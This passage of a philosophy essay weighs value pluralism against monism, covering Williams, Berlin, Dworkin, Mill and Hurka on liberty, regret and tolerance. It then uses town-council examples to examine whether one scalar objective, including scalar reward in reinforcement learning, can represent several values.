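Williams's 1978 argument counted in favour of liberal societies only "to this extent", and he never said that they realise more values than every possible alternative. In their 1994 reply, Berlin and Williams describe how modest the connection between pluralism and liberalism can be. They think that pluralism can support liberalism through a value such as diversity or autonomy even if other philosophies support it too, because "a good cause can have more than one friend". They agree with Crowder in rejecting the argument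 from tolerance that he had examined, but allow that pluralism and tolerance are related in some more complicated way.

Crowder asks why a pluralist should not choose the illiberal option. Berlin and Williams reply that anybody can ask this, including a liberal, and that Crowder's argument does not show that pluralists must find it especially hard to answer. They do not offer an answer that holds for every society. They expect discussion of liberalism's social and political stability to reveal its weaknesses, and history to teach people its strengths.

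They wrote that the actual enemies of liberalism usually offer "brutal and fraudulent simplifications". This is a historical judgement, which their short reply does not document. It applies to governments that close churches and universities and promise national greatness in return, but not to a society of willing monks who let their neighbours come and go. A liberal defending free worship and free inquiry against such a government can point to particular values that it suppresses, without having to show that liberal societies contain more values than any other society could.

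## Monist replies

Williams starts from the premise that there are many genuine values and that they compete. A hedonist denies that there are many. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that there are several political values, but argued that they do not compete if people understand them properly. Other monists agree with much of what pluralists say about variety and regret, but claim that a single basic value can explain it equally well.

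### If only one value is basic

Williams wrote that if there are many competing genuine values, a single-valued society neglects some of them. Monists reject that condition. If pleasure is the only basic value, a society devoted to pleasure neglects nothing basic, however few arts and sciences it has. On this view, a village without music lacks something only if music would have pleased the villagers more than whatever they do instead.

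This reply defends only a society organised around the right value. To a hedonist, a city devoted to military strength, honour or national greatness neglects pleasure, the only thing that matters. Monists can therefore criticise most single-valued societies as severely as pluralists do. Monists who are unsure which value is the right one also have a reason for caution.

Pluralists respond that no single value could account for everything worth having. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, mentions the pleasure of eating roast pork, knowledge of the laws of the universe, Georg Büchner's play *Danton's Death* and loving relationships. These seem good in very different ways. A hedonist can answer that they are all means to pleasure, and that means to the same end often differ.

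Blum tests this answer by comparing two lives, an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. One person knows a good deal about physics, art and history. Another has been fooled into thinking he knows just as much, and his life contains the same balance of pleasure and pain. Most people think the second life lacks something. Blum argues that a hedonist who calls this intuition a mistake has to explain why the mistake is so common and persistent, and says he knows of no good explanation.

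The example of the deceived man is a strong objection to hedonism, but not to every kind of monism. Some monists think the one basic value is the satisfaction of preferences. If the man wanted to know physics, and not just to feel as though he did, they can say his life lacks something because he did not get what he wanted. They would have more trouble with a man who never cared about knowledge and gladly chose the illusion. A pluralist would say that he too is missing something worth having, but people who are not already pluralists may well disagree.

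### Variety as a means

John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian who defended variety as strongly as any pluralist. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living" as long as they do not injure others. He thought that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths, so they should test the worth of different ways of life in practice.

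In a town where everybody farms, nobody knows whether fishing would suit some people better. If a few families try it and thrive, the whole town learns that it does. One basic value is enough for this argument for variety, because the families may be learning only how happy fishing makes them. A monist can add that different people thrive on different things, and that an activity often adds less to well-being the more of it people already do. In practice, her ideal society might look much like Crowder's.

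But the monist's support for variety depends on the facts. In the same chapter, Mill called diversity a good until people become far better at seeing every side of a question. If the town learned for certain that everyone was happier farming, his argument from fallibility would give it no reason to keep any fishermen. A pluralist could still think the town had lost something by giving up fishing.

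Friendship and knowledge are harder cases, because people care about them even when something else would make them happier. Suppose an evening with friends gives people 6 units of well-being on average, and a new game played alone gives them 9. If friendship matters only as a source of well-being, people with one free evening should play the game. On the same assumption, a society that gave up friendship for the game would have improved, as long as the game never became dull and left nobody lonely.

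A monist may reply that no such game exists. She is probably right, but then friendship is safe only because nobody has invented a good enough substitute. She can also reply that people enjoy the benefits of friendship only if they do not keep calculating them. Someone who drops his friends whenever he could have a better evening without them will soon lose them, so she has good reason to bring up children to be loyal even when loyalty means giving something up.

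Mill took this view of virtue. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that people should love virtue for itself, even in individual cases where it does not bring its usual benefits. The same reasoning counts against dropping a friend for one better evening, but not against permanently replacing friendship with something that gives people more well-being and requires no loyalty.

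Another reply is Mill's view that happiness has many ingredients, each desirable in itself, and that music and health are parts of happiness as well as means to it. If friendship is also a part, people who give it up for the game lose some of their happiness, and the game may not make up for it. But happiness then begins to look like a name for a collection of basic values, much like well-being in Crowder's pluralism.

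What Blum calls moderate monism holds that the one basic value varies in quality as well as quantity. Mill, for example, ranked some pleasures above others, so five units of pleasure from a lifetime's achievement might outweigh five from eating ice cream. Blum challenges this view by asking how the five units from achievement compare with a million from ice cream, and why achievement and ice cream should count as two qualities of one value rather than as two values.

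A monist who holds that only the amount of well-being matters therefore can't protect friendship when something else would produce more well-being. She can give friendship some protection by treating it as a part of well-being that matters in its own right, but she then concedes most of what pluralists want. Pluralists can't promise that friendship will always take priority either, but they can say that something is lost when people give it up, even if the exchange was worth making.

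Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that virtue is not originally part of happiness but can become part of it, as it does for people who come to love it for its own sake. This makes it hard to explain what is bad about forgetting a value. If a country stopped teaching anyone to love knowledge, after a few generations knowledge would not be part of anyone's happiness there. Mill could object only if people had become less happy overall, while a pluralist could object even if they had not.

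### Regret over the lesser good

Pluralists often argue that monists cannot explain regret. A man who spends his Saturdays with a sick friend may choose rightly and still regret letting down his neighbours. Johnson explained the reasoning in a 1996 symposium of the Brown Electronic Article Review Service (BEARS). If the two goods are of the same kind, the greater one lacks nothing that the lesser one had, so there is nothing to regret.

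The symposium was about Thomas Hurka's article *Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret*, which rejects this reasoning. Hurka is a moderate pluralist, so he was not defending monism as true. In a reply to the symposium's critics, Hurka (1996) restated his view that regret is rational only if the forgone good is a separate *instance* of something good, but that it need not be a separate *kind* of good.

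Barlow (2013), in *Value Monism and its Consequences*, quotes an example in which regret would make no sense. You can give someone five units of pleasure by playing her a song, or ten units by playing her that song and another. If you play both, you can't rationally regret passing up the five-unit option, because she has had everything it offered.

Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good may have to give either ten units of it to one person or five to another. They can choose the ten and still regret that the second person went without, because the first person's ten units do not include the second person's five.

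Hurka thinks the same can happen within one life. Someone might choose a greater pleasure now over a lesser one later, or the pleasure of eating bagels over the lesser pleasure of discussing philosophy. Eating a bagel feels nothing like discussing philosophy, so the greater pleasure does not contain the lesser. Blum takes Hurka to be giving the way a pleasure feels a weight of its own, which would bring him closer to pluralism. But Hurka says regret is rational here even if the discussion would have been good only because it was pleasant. The difference in feeling just shows that the eater has missed a separate pleasure.

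These examples rest on Hurka's general view that people should care about each good in proportion to its value. On this view, someone who gets the greater of two goods should feel more pleasure at having it than regret at missing the other. As Hooker (1996) explains, the regret should also be weaker the more remote the possibility of getting the missed good.

If Hurka is right, the case of the sick friend is not good evidence for pluralism. The neighbours and the friend are different people, so a hedonist in the man's place could regret the pleasure the neighbours missed.

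Michael Stocker, whose work on regret was Hurka's main target, replied with the example of a parent who spends most of his free time with a sick child and regrets having less for the child's brother (Stocker 1996). The regret makes sense because each child matters separately, and Stocker argues that anyone who feels it is already a pluralist. Someone who sees a film at one cinema has no reason to regret missing exactly the same pleasure at another. Stocker thinks that if only the total amount of pleasure mattered, the brothers would be like the two cinemas, only different places for pleasure to occur.

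He also warns that a clever theorist can make any theory look monistic by claiming that there is one good and putting every other difference into the rules for acting on it. For example, the rules might give more weight to benefits for one's own child or for someone to whom one has made a promise.

Hurka answers that a theory is monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, regardless of its account of right action. He suggests that people who care how pleasure is distributed may value equality as a second good. A strict hedonist cannot accept this without becoming a pluralist. But the bagel case does not involve distribution between people, and Hurka's argument still works there. The case of the two cinemas is not a counterexample, because the pleasures in it feel exactly alike.

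Stocker's way of counting values would also weaken Williams's argument. If each person's happiness is a separate value, a society of a million hedonists has a million values even if it has no art or scholarship, so Williams could hardly call it single-valued.

Blum defends the argument from regret in another way, drawing on the philosopher Elinor Mason. He accepts that a hedonist can be sorry that she could not please both people, but denies that she can regret her choice, since one person's pleasure is not a distinct value that she gave up. His own example is a mayor who builds a highway through a forest because this is best overall, but still has reason to regret her decision.

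The mayor's regret may not differ in the way Blum needs. She would build the road again, so she seems to regret only what was lost by building it. Hurka thinks a hedonist can likewise wish, to some degree, that she had brought about the other outcome, because it would have been better for the person who missed out. McIntyre (1996) objected that the hedonist is then judging the outcome by only part of the relevant information. Hurka replies that a pluralist does the same when she regrets not choosing an option that would have been better with respect to knowledge but worse overall. This reply seems right, and it leaves the monist and the pluralist in the same position.

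A hedonist still cannot explain every regret that a pluralist may have. The mayor might regret the loss of the forest even if no person or animal had ever enjoyed it. But she would feel this only if she already thought the forest had some worth apart from pleasure, so her regret could not be independent evidence for pluralism.

### Dworkin on values that support one another

Hedonists reduce many apparent values to one, while Dworkin kept several political values and denied that they conflict. In *Do Values Conflict?*, a lecture published in 2001, he argued that on the best understanding liberty and equality are "complementary, drawing on one another". He did not treat liberty as merely a means to equality, or both as means to something else, so his view leaves room for several basic values. Berlin's use of "monism" covers both Dworkin's view and the hedonist's.

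Barlow reserves "monism proper" for the belief in a single source of value, and distinguishes it from the belief that all genuine values form a coherent whole. People who hold the second belief and find two values in conflict will conclude that they have misunderstood one of them or that it is not genuine. They reject Williams's claim that values compete, while a monist proper, such as a hedonist, rejects his claim that there are many values.

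Dworkin holds that an account of any value must show why violating that value is bad and what people lose when it is violated. He thinks Mill and Berlin's account of liberty fails this test. They understood liberty as freedom to do whatever one might wish without interference, so they had to say that a law against theft restricts liberty, though justifiably. Dworkin asks whether anything of value is lost when the law stops someone from knocking a man down and taking his wallet. If not, liberty never included a right to do this, and the law takes no liberty away. He proposes that liberty is the freedom to use what is fairly yours as you wish, as long as you violate nobody's rights.

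Dworkin treats equality in the same way. If equality required everyone to have the same wealth whatever they chose to do, a government would have to take money from people who work and give it to people who could work but prefer leisure. He thinks nothing bad happens when a government refuses to do this. On his account, differences in wealth should reflect people's choices but not bad luck in their talents or health. The government would estimate what insurance against poverty people would have bought if everyone could have bought it on equal terms, collect the premiums as taxes, and pay the money to people who earn too little. Laws against theft then protect equality without compromising liberty, and free trade helps achieve equality.

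Dworkin says he chose his definitions to capture what is good about each value, so a critic who thinks he has simply defined the conflict away must show what the definitions leave out. He admits that there may be better definitions under which the values do conflict.

One problem is that Dworkin moves between asking whether anything of value is lost and asking whether anyone has been wronged. He says that if a country produced less great poetry because it showed equal concern for all its citizens, this would not be the kind of conflict that worries him, since fairness is more important than poetry. He even allows that it may always be better, as far as it goes, for people to have what they want. But Williams's argument is about losses, and a country with less great poetry is worse to that extent, even if it has treated its poets fairly. Even if Dworkin is right that a just government need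 never wrong anyone, Williams could still be right that it will have to give up things of value.

### The complaint about lost liberty

Williams and Dworkin argued about this for years, first in seminars at Oxford and then at a 1998 conference in New York on Berlin's legacy. *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz, 2023) reconstructs the dispute from their remarks and essays. Williams agreed with Dworkin that no political value of liberty could allow people to murder anyone they liked, but he denied that people lose liberty only when a government violates their rights.

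Williams began with "primitive freedom", the ability to do what one wants without coercion by other people. He thought anyone who pursues anything must care about this to some extent, because it would be hard to understand people who had projects but never minded when others thwarted them. Political liberty has to be narrower, because a complaint about lost liberty must be consistent with accepting that some legitimate state should exist. On these terms, someone could object to Franco's rule, because he could want a different government in Spain, but nobody could object to living under any state at all.

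Dworkin and Williams disagreed about cases such as a government that abolishes private schools to make children's opportunities more equal. Dworkin could deny that this would be rightful in present circumstances. But if it were rightful, he would have to say that parents had lost some freedom but no liberty. Williams thought parents could accept that the government was entitled to close the schools and still reasonably resent the closure as a loss of liberty.

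Queloz finds two reasons in Williams for preferring the wider idea of liberty. One is that people who lose a political dispute need a way to press their complaint. If liberty extends only as far as their rights, they cannot complain of lost liberty when a restriction is rightful. Dworkin has a partial answer, because the losers can argue that the government has failed to recognise one of their rights. But they can't admit that they have no such right and still say that they have lost some liberty.

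The other reason is that, as Williams thought, telling the parents to revise their definition of liberty after they lose would often not be "prudent, or citizenly, or respectful of their experience". It could make them less willing to accept the decision and treat them as confused when they have only lost a vote. The government can admit that its policy has deprived them of something without admitting that the policy is wrong.

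Dworkin complained that pluralists use conflict as an excuse to avoid the hard work of finding the right understanding of each value. He also thought that if liberty and equality really conflicted, a government would sometimes have to wrong some citizens whatever it did. He thought this was a good reason to look for an understanding of the two values that avoids the conflict. At the conference he conceded that individuals may face such choices in their own lives, and claimed only that governments might escape them.

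Queloz points out that Dworkin's wish to spare citizens such wrongs is a human concern too, so Dworkin and Williams were closer than they first appear. But he thinks they understood politics differently. Dworkin treated political opponents rather like judges who disagree about how to interpret a shared text, whereas Williams thought opponents often had no shared text.

As Queloz stresses, Williams's argument is about which idea of liberty people should use, and does not rest on an independent account of what liberty is. It could therefore show that a government should speak to the parents as if they had lost some liberty, without showing that they have. Dworkin could suggest that the government instead tell them that they have lost some *freedom*, and that it is sorry. If the government means that this freedom was worth having, it admits that the parents have lost something of value for the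 sake of equality. Williams's 1978 argument needs only this, whatever the loss is called. If the government thinks the freedom was worthless, the parents have little reason to be satisfied with the apology.

Williams may have relied too much on resentment. He proposed that if people sincerely think they have lost liberty, and are informed and willing to live under a legitimate state, others should accept that they have. A former slaveholder might meet all these conditions and resent abolition as an attack on his liberty. Williams left the weight of such complaints to political debate, so he could say that this one deserves none. But it seems better to say, as Dworkin would, that the slaveholder lost nothing he ever had a claim to.

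Dworkin is more convincing about robbers and slaveholders, and Williams about the parents who wanted to choose their children's school. A pluralist can accept both judgements, because she only needs to think that some justified restrictions deprive people of something of value, not that every restriction does.

### Monism and intolerance

Berlin thought monism was dangerous as well as false, because people who are sure they know the one true way to live may force others to follow it and claim to be setting them free. Talisse and the philosopher Scott Aikin argue that monism need not lead to intolerance, nor pluralism to tolerance.

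Monists can point to tolerant monists and to pluralists who suppress liberty. Mill was a monist and one of the best-known defenders of toleration. A religious believer might think that only salvation matters but that forced worship saves nobody, and so leave her neighbours alone. A minister might believe that liberty and national solidarity are both genuine values, decide that solidarity matters more at present, and close a minority's newspapers while sincerely regretting the lost liberty. His critics would have to argue that liberty matters more in this case, because pluralism by itself does not show that he has made the wrong choice.

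Barlow similarly concludes that the danger Berlin describes depends mainly on what people think morality requires of them, and much less on how many basic values they believe in. Drawing on Hurka, he says that monists who measure everything by one value can recognise the losses they impose, though they will compensate the losers only if this increases the total amount of that value. People who think all genuine values fit together can doubt whether they have identified those values correctly, and may count respect for dissenters among them.

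This shows that monism and tolerance are compatible, but Berlin also claimed that monists have historically tended to be intolerant, and one tolerant monist does not refute that. Barlow accepts that this is an empirical question and says that one would have to compare the records of different monist views. A fair test would also have to include people who believed in many values and persecuted others anyway.

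Berlin's warning about sacrifices for a perfect society applies only to people who expect a final harmony. A hedonist who thinks even the happiest possible society would contain some misery cannot promise such harmony, though she might still accept great suffering for a larger gain in happiness. Dworkin hoped for harmony among political values, but his version includes individual rights and equal concern for every citizen, which would rule out most of what Berlin feared.

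Berlin also treated the bad effects of monism as a practical reason for accepting pluralism. But even if monists have been more intolerant than pluralists, this does not show that monism is false. Williams objected to simplifying values for practical benefit, and his objection would also apply to someone who taught pluralism only because it makes people gentler. She too would be choosing what people should believe for its usefulness rather than its truth.

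## One value and one scale are different things

A hedonist and a pluralist could run a town with the same formula. Suppose the town devotes x units of effort to scholarship and y units to music, and the council tries to maximize 3x + 2y. A hedonist might take the 3 and the 2 to be the pleasure each unit produces. A pluralist might take them as a rough judgement of how much scholarship and music matter in this town, without believing that both get their value from some third thing. Both people would rank every plan in the same order.

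A scalar objective ranks outcomes on one scale, but it can include several values, as when a city might give points to both watchtowers and concerts. Let x, y and z stand for a town's amounts of scholarship, music and mercy. A council that maximises U = x values only scholarship, so it ranks a town with 10 units of scholarship and nothing else equal to a town with 10 units of each. A council that maximises U = f(x, y, z), where f is some rule for combining the three amounts into one number, also uses one scale but can prefer the second town. If f adds the amounts, the second town scores 30 and the first scores 10.

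A score need not measure anything that people value in itself. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that two scoring rules can give the same outcome quite different numbers and still express the same preferences. A score of 4.3 means nothing apart from the ordering it belongs to. Someone can therefore use a score to rank outcomes without treating it as a super-value, just as a teacher can grade essays without thinking that marks make an essay good.

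### Ten units to divide

Suppose the town has 10 units of effort to divide between scholarship and music. Under 3x + 2y, each unit adds 3 to the score if it goes to scholarship and 2 if it goes to music, so the council puts everything into scholarship. This gives (10, 0) and a score of 30, while an even split would score 25. Music gets nothing, even though it is on the council's list and has two thirds of the weight of scholarship.

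A small change in the weights can also reverse the result. If the council gave music slightly more weight than schools, it would close the schools and spend everything on music. If the weights were equal, every division of the money would score the same, and the formula would give the council no reason to keep both.

Now suppose the council keeps the weights 3 and 2 but maximises 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) instead. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The first unit of scholarship adds about 2.1 to the score and the tenth adds about 0.3. The council does best by shifting effort from scholarship to music until a little more of either would add the same amount, which happens when 3/(1 + x) = 2/(1 + y). With 10 units in all, the town gets 6.2 units of scholarship and 3.8 of music.

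Diminishing returns help a value survive, but they don't guarantee it. If the weight on music fell from 2 to 0.25, even the first bit of music would add less than the last bit of scholarship, and the council would again spend everything on scholarship. The same would happen under the original weights of 3 and 2 in a very poor town with only half a unit to divide.

The returns may diminish because the easy discoveries have been made and the tenth scholar discovers less than the first, or because the council thinks each discovery matters less when the town already has many. In the first case, the logarithm describes how much knowledge the effort produces, and the formula is still a weighted sum of the knowledge and music the town gets. So fixed weights don't always eliminate a value. They do here because each unit of scholarship produces as much as the last and counts for as much.

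### A compromise that no weights select

Sometimes the town cannot divide its effort as it likes. Suppose it can build a university, a conservatory, or a small college that teaches both academic subjects and music. In units of scholarship and music, the university would give it (10, 0), the conservatory (0, 10) and the college (4, 4). The college is Pareto-efficient, because the university would give the town less music and the conservatory would give it less scholarship.

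Yet no weighted sum with positive weights ranks the college first. One of the two subjects must carry at least half the total weight. The institution that specialises in that subject scores ten times the subject's weight, which is at least five times the total, while the college scores only four times the total. The table shows the scores under several rules.

| Scoring rule | University (10, 0) | Conservatory (0, 10) | College (4, 4) | Highest score |
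|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | 8 | University and conservatory tie |
| 3x + 2y | 30 | 20 | 20 | University |
| 2x + 3y | 20 | 30 | 20 | Conservatory |
| xy | 0 | 0 | 16 | College |
| 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 | College |

Every rule in the table produces a single number, and two of them favour the college. The weighted sums rule it out because they let a large amount of one subject make up for having none of the other, at a fixed rate. A weighted sum can favour a balanced option if the option is good enough. Equal weights would put the college first if it offered (6, 6).

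None of this shows that the town ought to build the college. Some people will think a great university is worth more than a modest school of everything, and the sums express their view well. The product xy also has a fault, because it gives a town with a great university and no music the same score as a town with neither. The logarithmic rule avoids this and still favours the college. People who prefer the college can therefore keep using one number, as long as they choose a suitable formula.

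### Strict priority

A formula of this kind cannot express every ranking. Under a strict priority rule, for example, the smallest gain in justice outweighs any amount of loyalty. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score can represent such a ranking if the amounts of justice and loyalty vary continuously.

To see why, take two options with the same level of justice, one with some loyalty and one with none. The option with loyalty must score higher, so each level of justice takes up a stretch of the number line. These stretches cannot overlap, because any increase in justice outweighs any amount of loyalty. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, such as 1/2 or 17/5, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of justice. But if justice varies continuously, it has more levels than there are fractions.

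The difficulty disappears if justice comes in whole units, because a weighted sum can then give justice complete priority over loyalty. Suppose loyalty runs from 0 to 100. If a council multiplies justice by 101 and adds loyalty, one extra unit of justice always outweighs the largest possible loss of loyalty.

A single number can fail to represent strict priority even in ordinary choices, because probabilities vary continuously even when outcomes do not. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a plan worse than every plan that avoids it. Suppose a town regards a flood this way. If it gives a flood a score of minus one billion, a small enough chance of a flood will still be worth taking for cheaper electricity. The town needs two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected benefit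 if all goes well, and it compares benefits only when two plans are equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which represents such preferences with lists of numbers compared in order of priority. They accept that goals nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice.

This result does little to support pluralism. Someone who always puts justice first can rank every pair of options by a general rule, and Berlin and Williams reject such rules as well as common units. So a ranking that can't be expressed as one number may still not be pluralist.

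### Options that nobody can rank

Incomplete rankings bear more directly on pluralism. If two options each have a score, either one score is higher or they are equal, so scores cannot leave the options unranked the way a value-by-value comparison left the societies (8,0,0) and (5,4,2). As that example showed, being unranked is not the same as being equal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction with fruit in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone may be equally happy with an apple or a banana, which is different from having no preference between them at all.

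In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single score can match such preferences wherever they do rank a pair. But the score also ranks the other pairs, and nobody can tell from the numbers which comparisons the person had made.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of scoring rules can represent preferences among gambles that a single rule can't. Their theorem keeps the usual assumptions about independence and continuity but drops the assumption that people can rank every pair. One gamble is at least as good as another if every rule in the set gives it at least as high an expected score. If some rules score the first gamble higher and others score the second higher, the two are unranked.

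Suppose the set contains the rules 3x + y and x + 3y. The university scores 30 on the first and 10 on the second, while the college scores 16 on both, so the rules give different rankings and the two institutions are unranked. But (9, 4) scores higher than (4, 5) on both rules, by 31 to 17 and by 21 to 19, although (4, 5) has more music. This conflict can be settled because the loss of music is small and the gain in scholarship is large. This fits the moderate pluralism of Berlin and Williams quite well.

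The philosopher Austin Spizzirri draws a stronger conclusion in *The Specification Trap* (2026), arguing that if Berlin is right that values have no common measure, then no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function scores outcomes by preference and so ranks every pair of them. Spizzirri says pluralism denies that such a ranking exists.

His conclusion follows if some outcomes are unranked, but the lack of a common measure doesn't establish that they are. Three judges might discuss the university, the conservatory and the college and agree on an order, for reasons particular to their town. A clerk could then write 3, 2 and 1 beside the names. These numbers would represent the judges' ranking perfectly, even though the judges started without a formula and never converted music into scholarship.

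A clerk might record judgements as numbers after they are made, while a council might adopt a formula in advance and apply it to every future case. Berlin and Williams would object to the council's formula, because they expect any general rule to get some cases wrong, but they could have no objection to the clerk's record. Only someone who thinks that even the best judges would have to leave some pairs of options unranked can say that assigning the numbers is impossible as well as unhelpful.

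Spizzirri also argues that people who keep several objectives separate still have to choose one option, and that unless they choose arbitrarily or ask someone to judge each case, they implicitly weight the objectives. The town with the three buildings is a counterexample if "weighting" means fixed weights. The town can choose the college for good reasons, even though no set of fixed weights would select it.

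### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in artificial intelligence have debated much the same question. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise its reward, the robot would need memory to find the utensils, language to predict the next mess, and enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess.

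This robot would have many abilities but only one objective. It would use language as a means to a clean kitchen, much as a hedonist thinks people should keep friends for the sake of pleasure. Silver and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, a program that learned to balance attack and defence in Go from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These examples do not show that a system with a single-valued objective would preserve other values, and Silver and colleagues do not claim that it would.

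They also say that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Their critics concentrated on this claim, which is about objectives of the form f(x, y, z). In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that intelligent systems should receive a separate reward for each objective. They accept that a system with a scalar reward may be maximising a combination of objectives, so they do not confuse one scale with one value. But they point out that a linear weighting cannot produce some efficient compromises, and that no scalar can express a strict priority.

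Both points are correct within limits. The compromises are missing because of the weighted sum, as they are when the town cannot choose its college, and a different formula would recover them. The point about priority holds for continuous quantities.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. A brain region may represent something like a common currency, but the exchange rates change, so that food counts for more when an animal is hungry and water when it is thirsty. This is good evidence against fixed weights but not against a single score, because the formula could include how hungry and thirsty the animal is. They add that one signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a score can also depend on time, and it is unclear why a longer delay would prevent combining the two.

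Vamplew and colleagues describe natural selection as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. Yet it has produced animals that seek food, company and relief from pain, mostly without any thought of reproduction, so a process with one objective can apparently create creatures that pursue many things. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system trained on a scalar reward might develop several internal rewards in a similar way, but they think it more practical to design them explicitly.

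Their most persuasive argument is that combining rewards into one number loses information. In the published version of their reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) imagine a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel in fixed proportions. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the car has to learn again from a new reward, because the old one did not record how much fuel each way of driving used. A car that had received the four rewards separately could switch at once to a more economical way of driving that it had already learned. The product rule is a simpler example of the same loss. It gives (4, 4), (2, 8) and (16, 1) the same score of 16, and someone who sees only the 16 cannot recover the amounts. This is a good reason to keep the separate amounts on record, but it does not show that the combined reward was a bad guide to what people wanted before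 the fuel price changed.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who use several rewards often assume a utility function that turns the reward totals into one number. They object to combining the rewards too early, because the system has to apply a non-linear utility function to the accumulated totals rather than to the rewards at each step.

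When two values are scored and multiplied, the ranking of plans can depend on whether the scores are multiplied each year or only after they are totalled. Suppose a travelling school teaches only scholarship in one year and only music in the next, so that the town's scores for scholarship and music are (10, 0) and then (0, 10). If the school teaches both every year, the town gets (4, 4) twice. Multiplying within each year and then adding gives 0 for the alternating plan and 32 for the mixed one. But over the two years the alternating plan totals (10, 10), with a product of 100, while the mixed plan totals (8, 8), with a product of 64. Someone who cares about the totals should alternate, but would wrongly choose the mixed plan by adding up yearly products.

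### When rewards can express a goal

*Reward is enough* makes a claim about abilities, and distinguishes it from an older claim by Richard Sutton, one of its authors. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that people can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Several formal results now show what the hypothesis assumes.

Abel and Ho describe a theorem that Abel and other colleagues published in 2021, on rewards that depend only on the latest step. It shows that such rewards cannot express every way of dividing courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose a town wants exactly one festival a year and does not mind whether it is in spring or autumn. It gives each season a reward based only on whether that season has a festival, and adds the two. The two acceptable years (spring only and autumn only) together contain one spring with a festival, one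 spring without, one autumn with and one autumn without. So do the two unacceptable years, one with both festivals and one with neither. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the acceptable years cannot both score higher than both of the unacceptable ones.

Scoring the whole year with a single number, 1 for exactly one festival and 0 for anything else, would solve the problem. So would an autumn reward that depended on what happened in spring. The obstacle is again a rule that adds up separate parts. The town has only one goal here, so the problem does not come from having several values.

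Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a reward of this kind can express. The preferences must satisfy four conditions from the standard theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the rankings never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles equally with the same third gamble never changes which is better.
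- Continuity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

These four conditions are enough to give whole histories a single score. The reward for each step could then be the change it makes to the score, but calculating that change might require remembering the entire past. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition so that the reward can be calculated from the latest step alone. An earlier step may reduce how much later differences matter, but it must not reverse any preference about what comes next. The town with the festivals breaks this condition, because a festival in spring makes it prefer an autumn without one.

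Their theorem does not show that people's goals satisfy the five conditions. A company might want its deliveries to be as fast as possible while keeping the average number of accidents below a limit. It would choose a slow route that stays within the limit over a fast one that exceeds it. But if it uses a very safe route for half of its trips, it may be able to use the fast route for the rest and stay within the limit. Its preference between the fast and slow routes would then reverse, which violates independence, one of the five conditions. A defender of scalar reward can call the company irrational, while a critic can call its policy sensible and the condition too strict.

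Pluralists have most reason to question completeness, which requires that any two options can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) asks how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same "currency", and argues that scalar rewards can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. The paper is right about incomparability but wrong about incommensurability. A person may prefer the walk, and may even know what gamble on it would be as good as breakfast, without thinking that the two contain amounts of one good. The numbers assigned to them then represent how she ranks gambles. A pluralist can still object to completeness, but only on the ground that some comparisons have no answer.

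Disagreement between people can also make a single score impossible. AI developers often fit a reward to many people's choices between pairs of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of pooled choices favour the first response over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. No single score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to rate the first response higher than itself.

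Such a circle can arise even when everyone's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2, then two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A score could represent each person's ranking separately, and all three could even be hedonists who disagree about what gives people pleasure. So the fact that no single score fits the group's majority preferences doesn't show that anyone in the group holds incommensurable values.

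In 2026 Abel and Ho listed several ways of stating goals that express more than a reward based on the latest step, including constraints, strict priorities and goals that any good enough result would meet. They also note that researchers like the standard reward partly because it is easy to compute with. That may be a good reason to use it, but it is not evidence that people's values have the same form as that reward.

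### When a single score leads to neglect

Williams's argument applies directly to a council that maximises U = x, because the council pursues one value and neglects any others. It does not apply in the same way to a council that maximises f(x, y, z), because that council pursues several values and is single-valued only in that it measures them on one scale.

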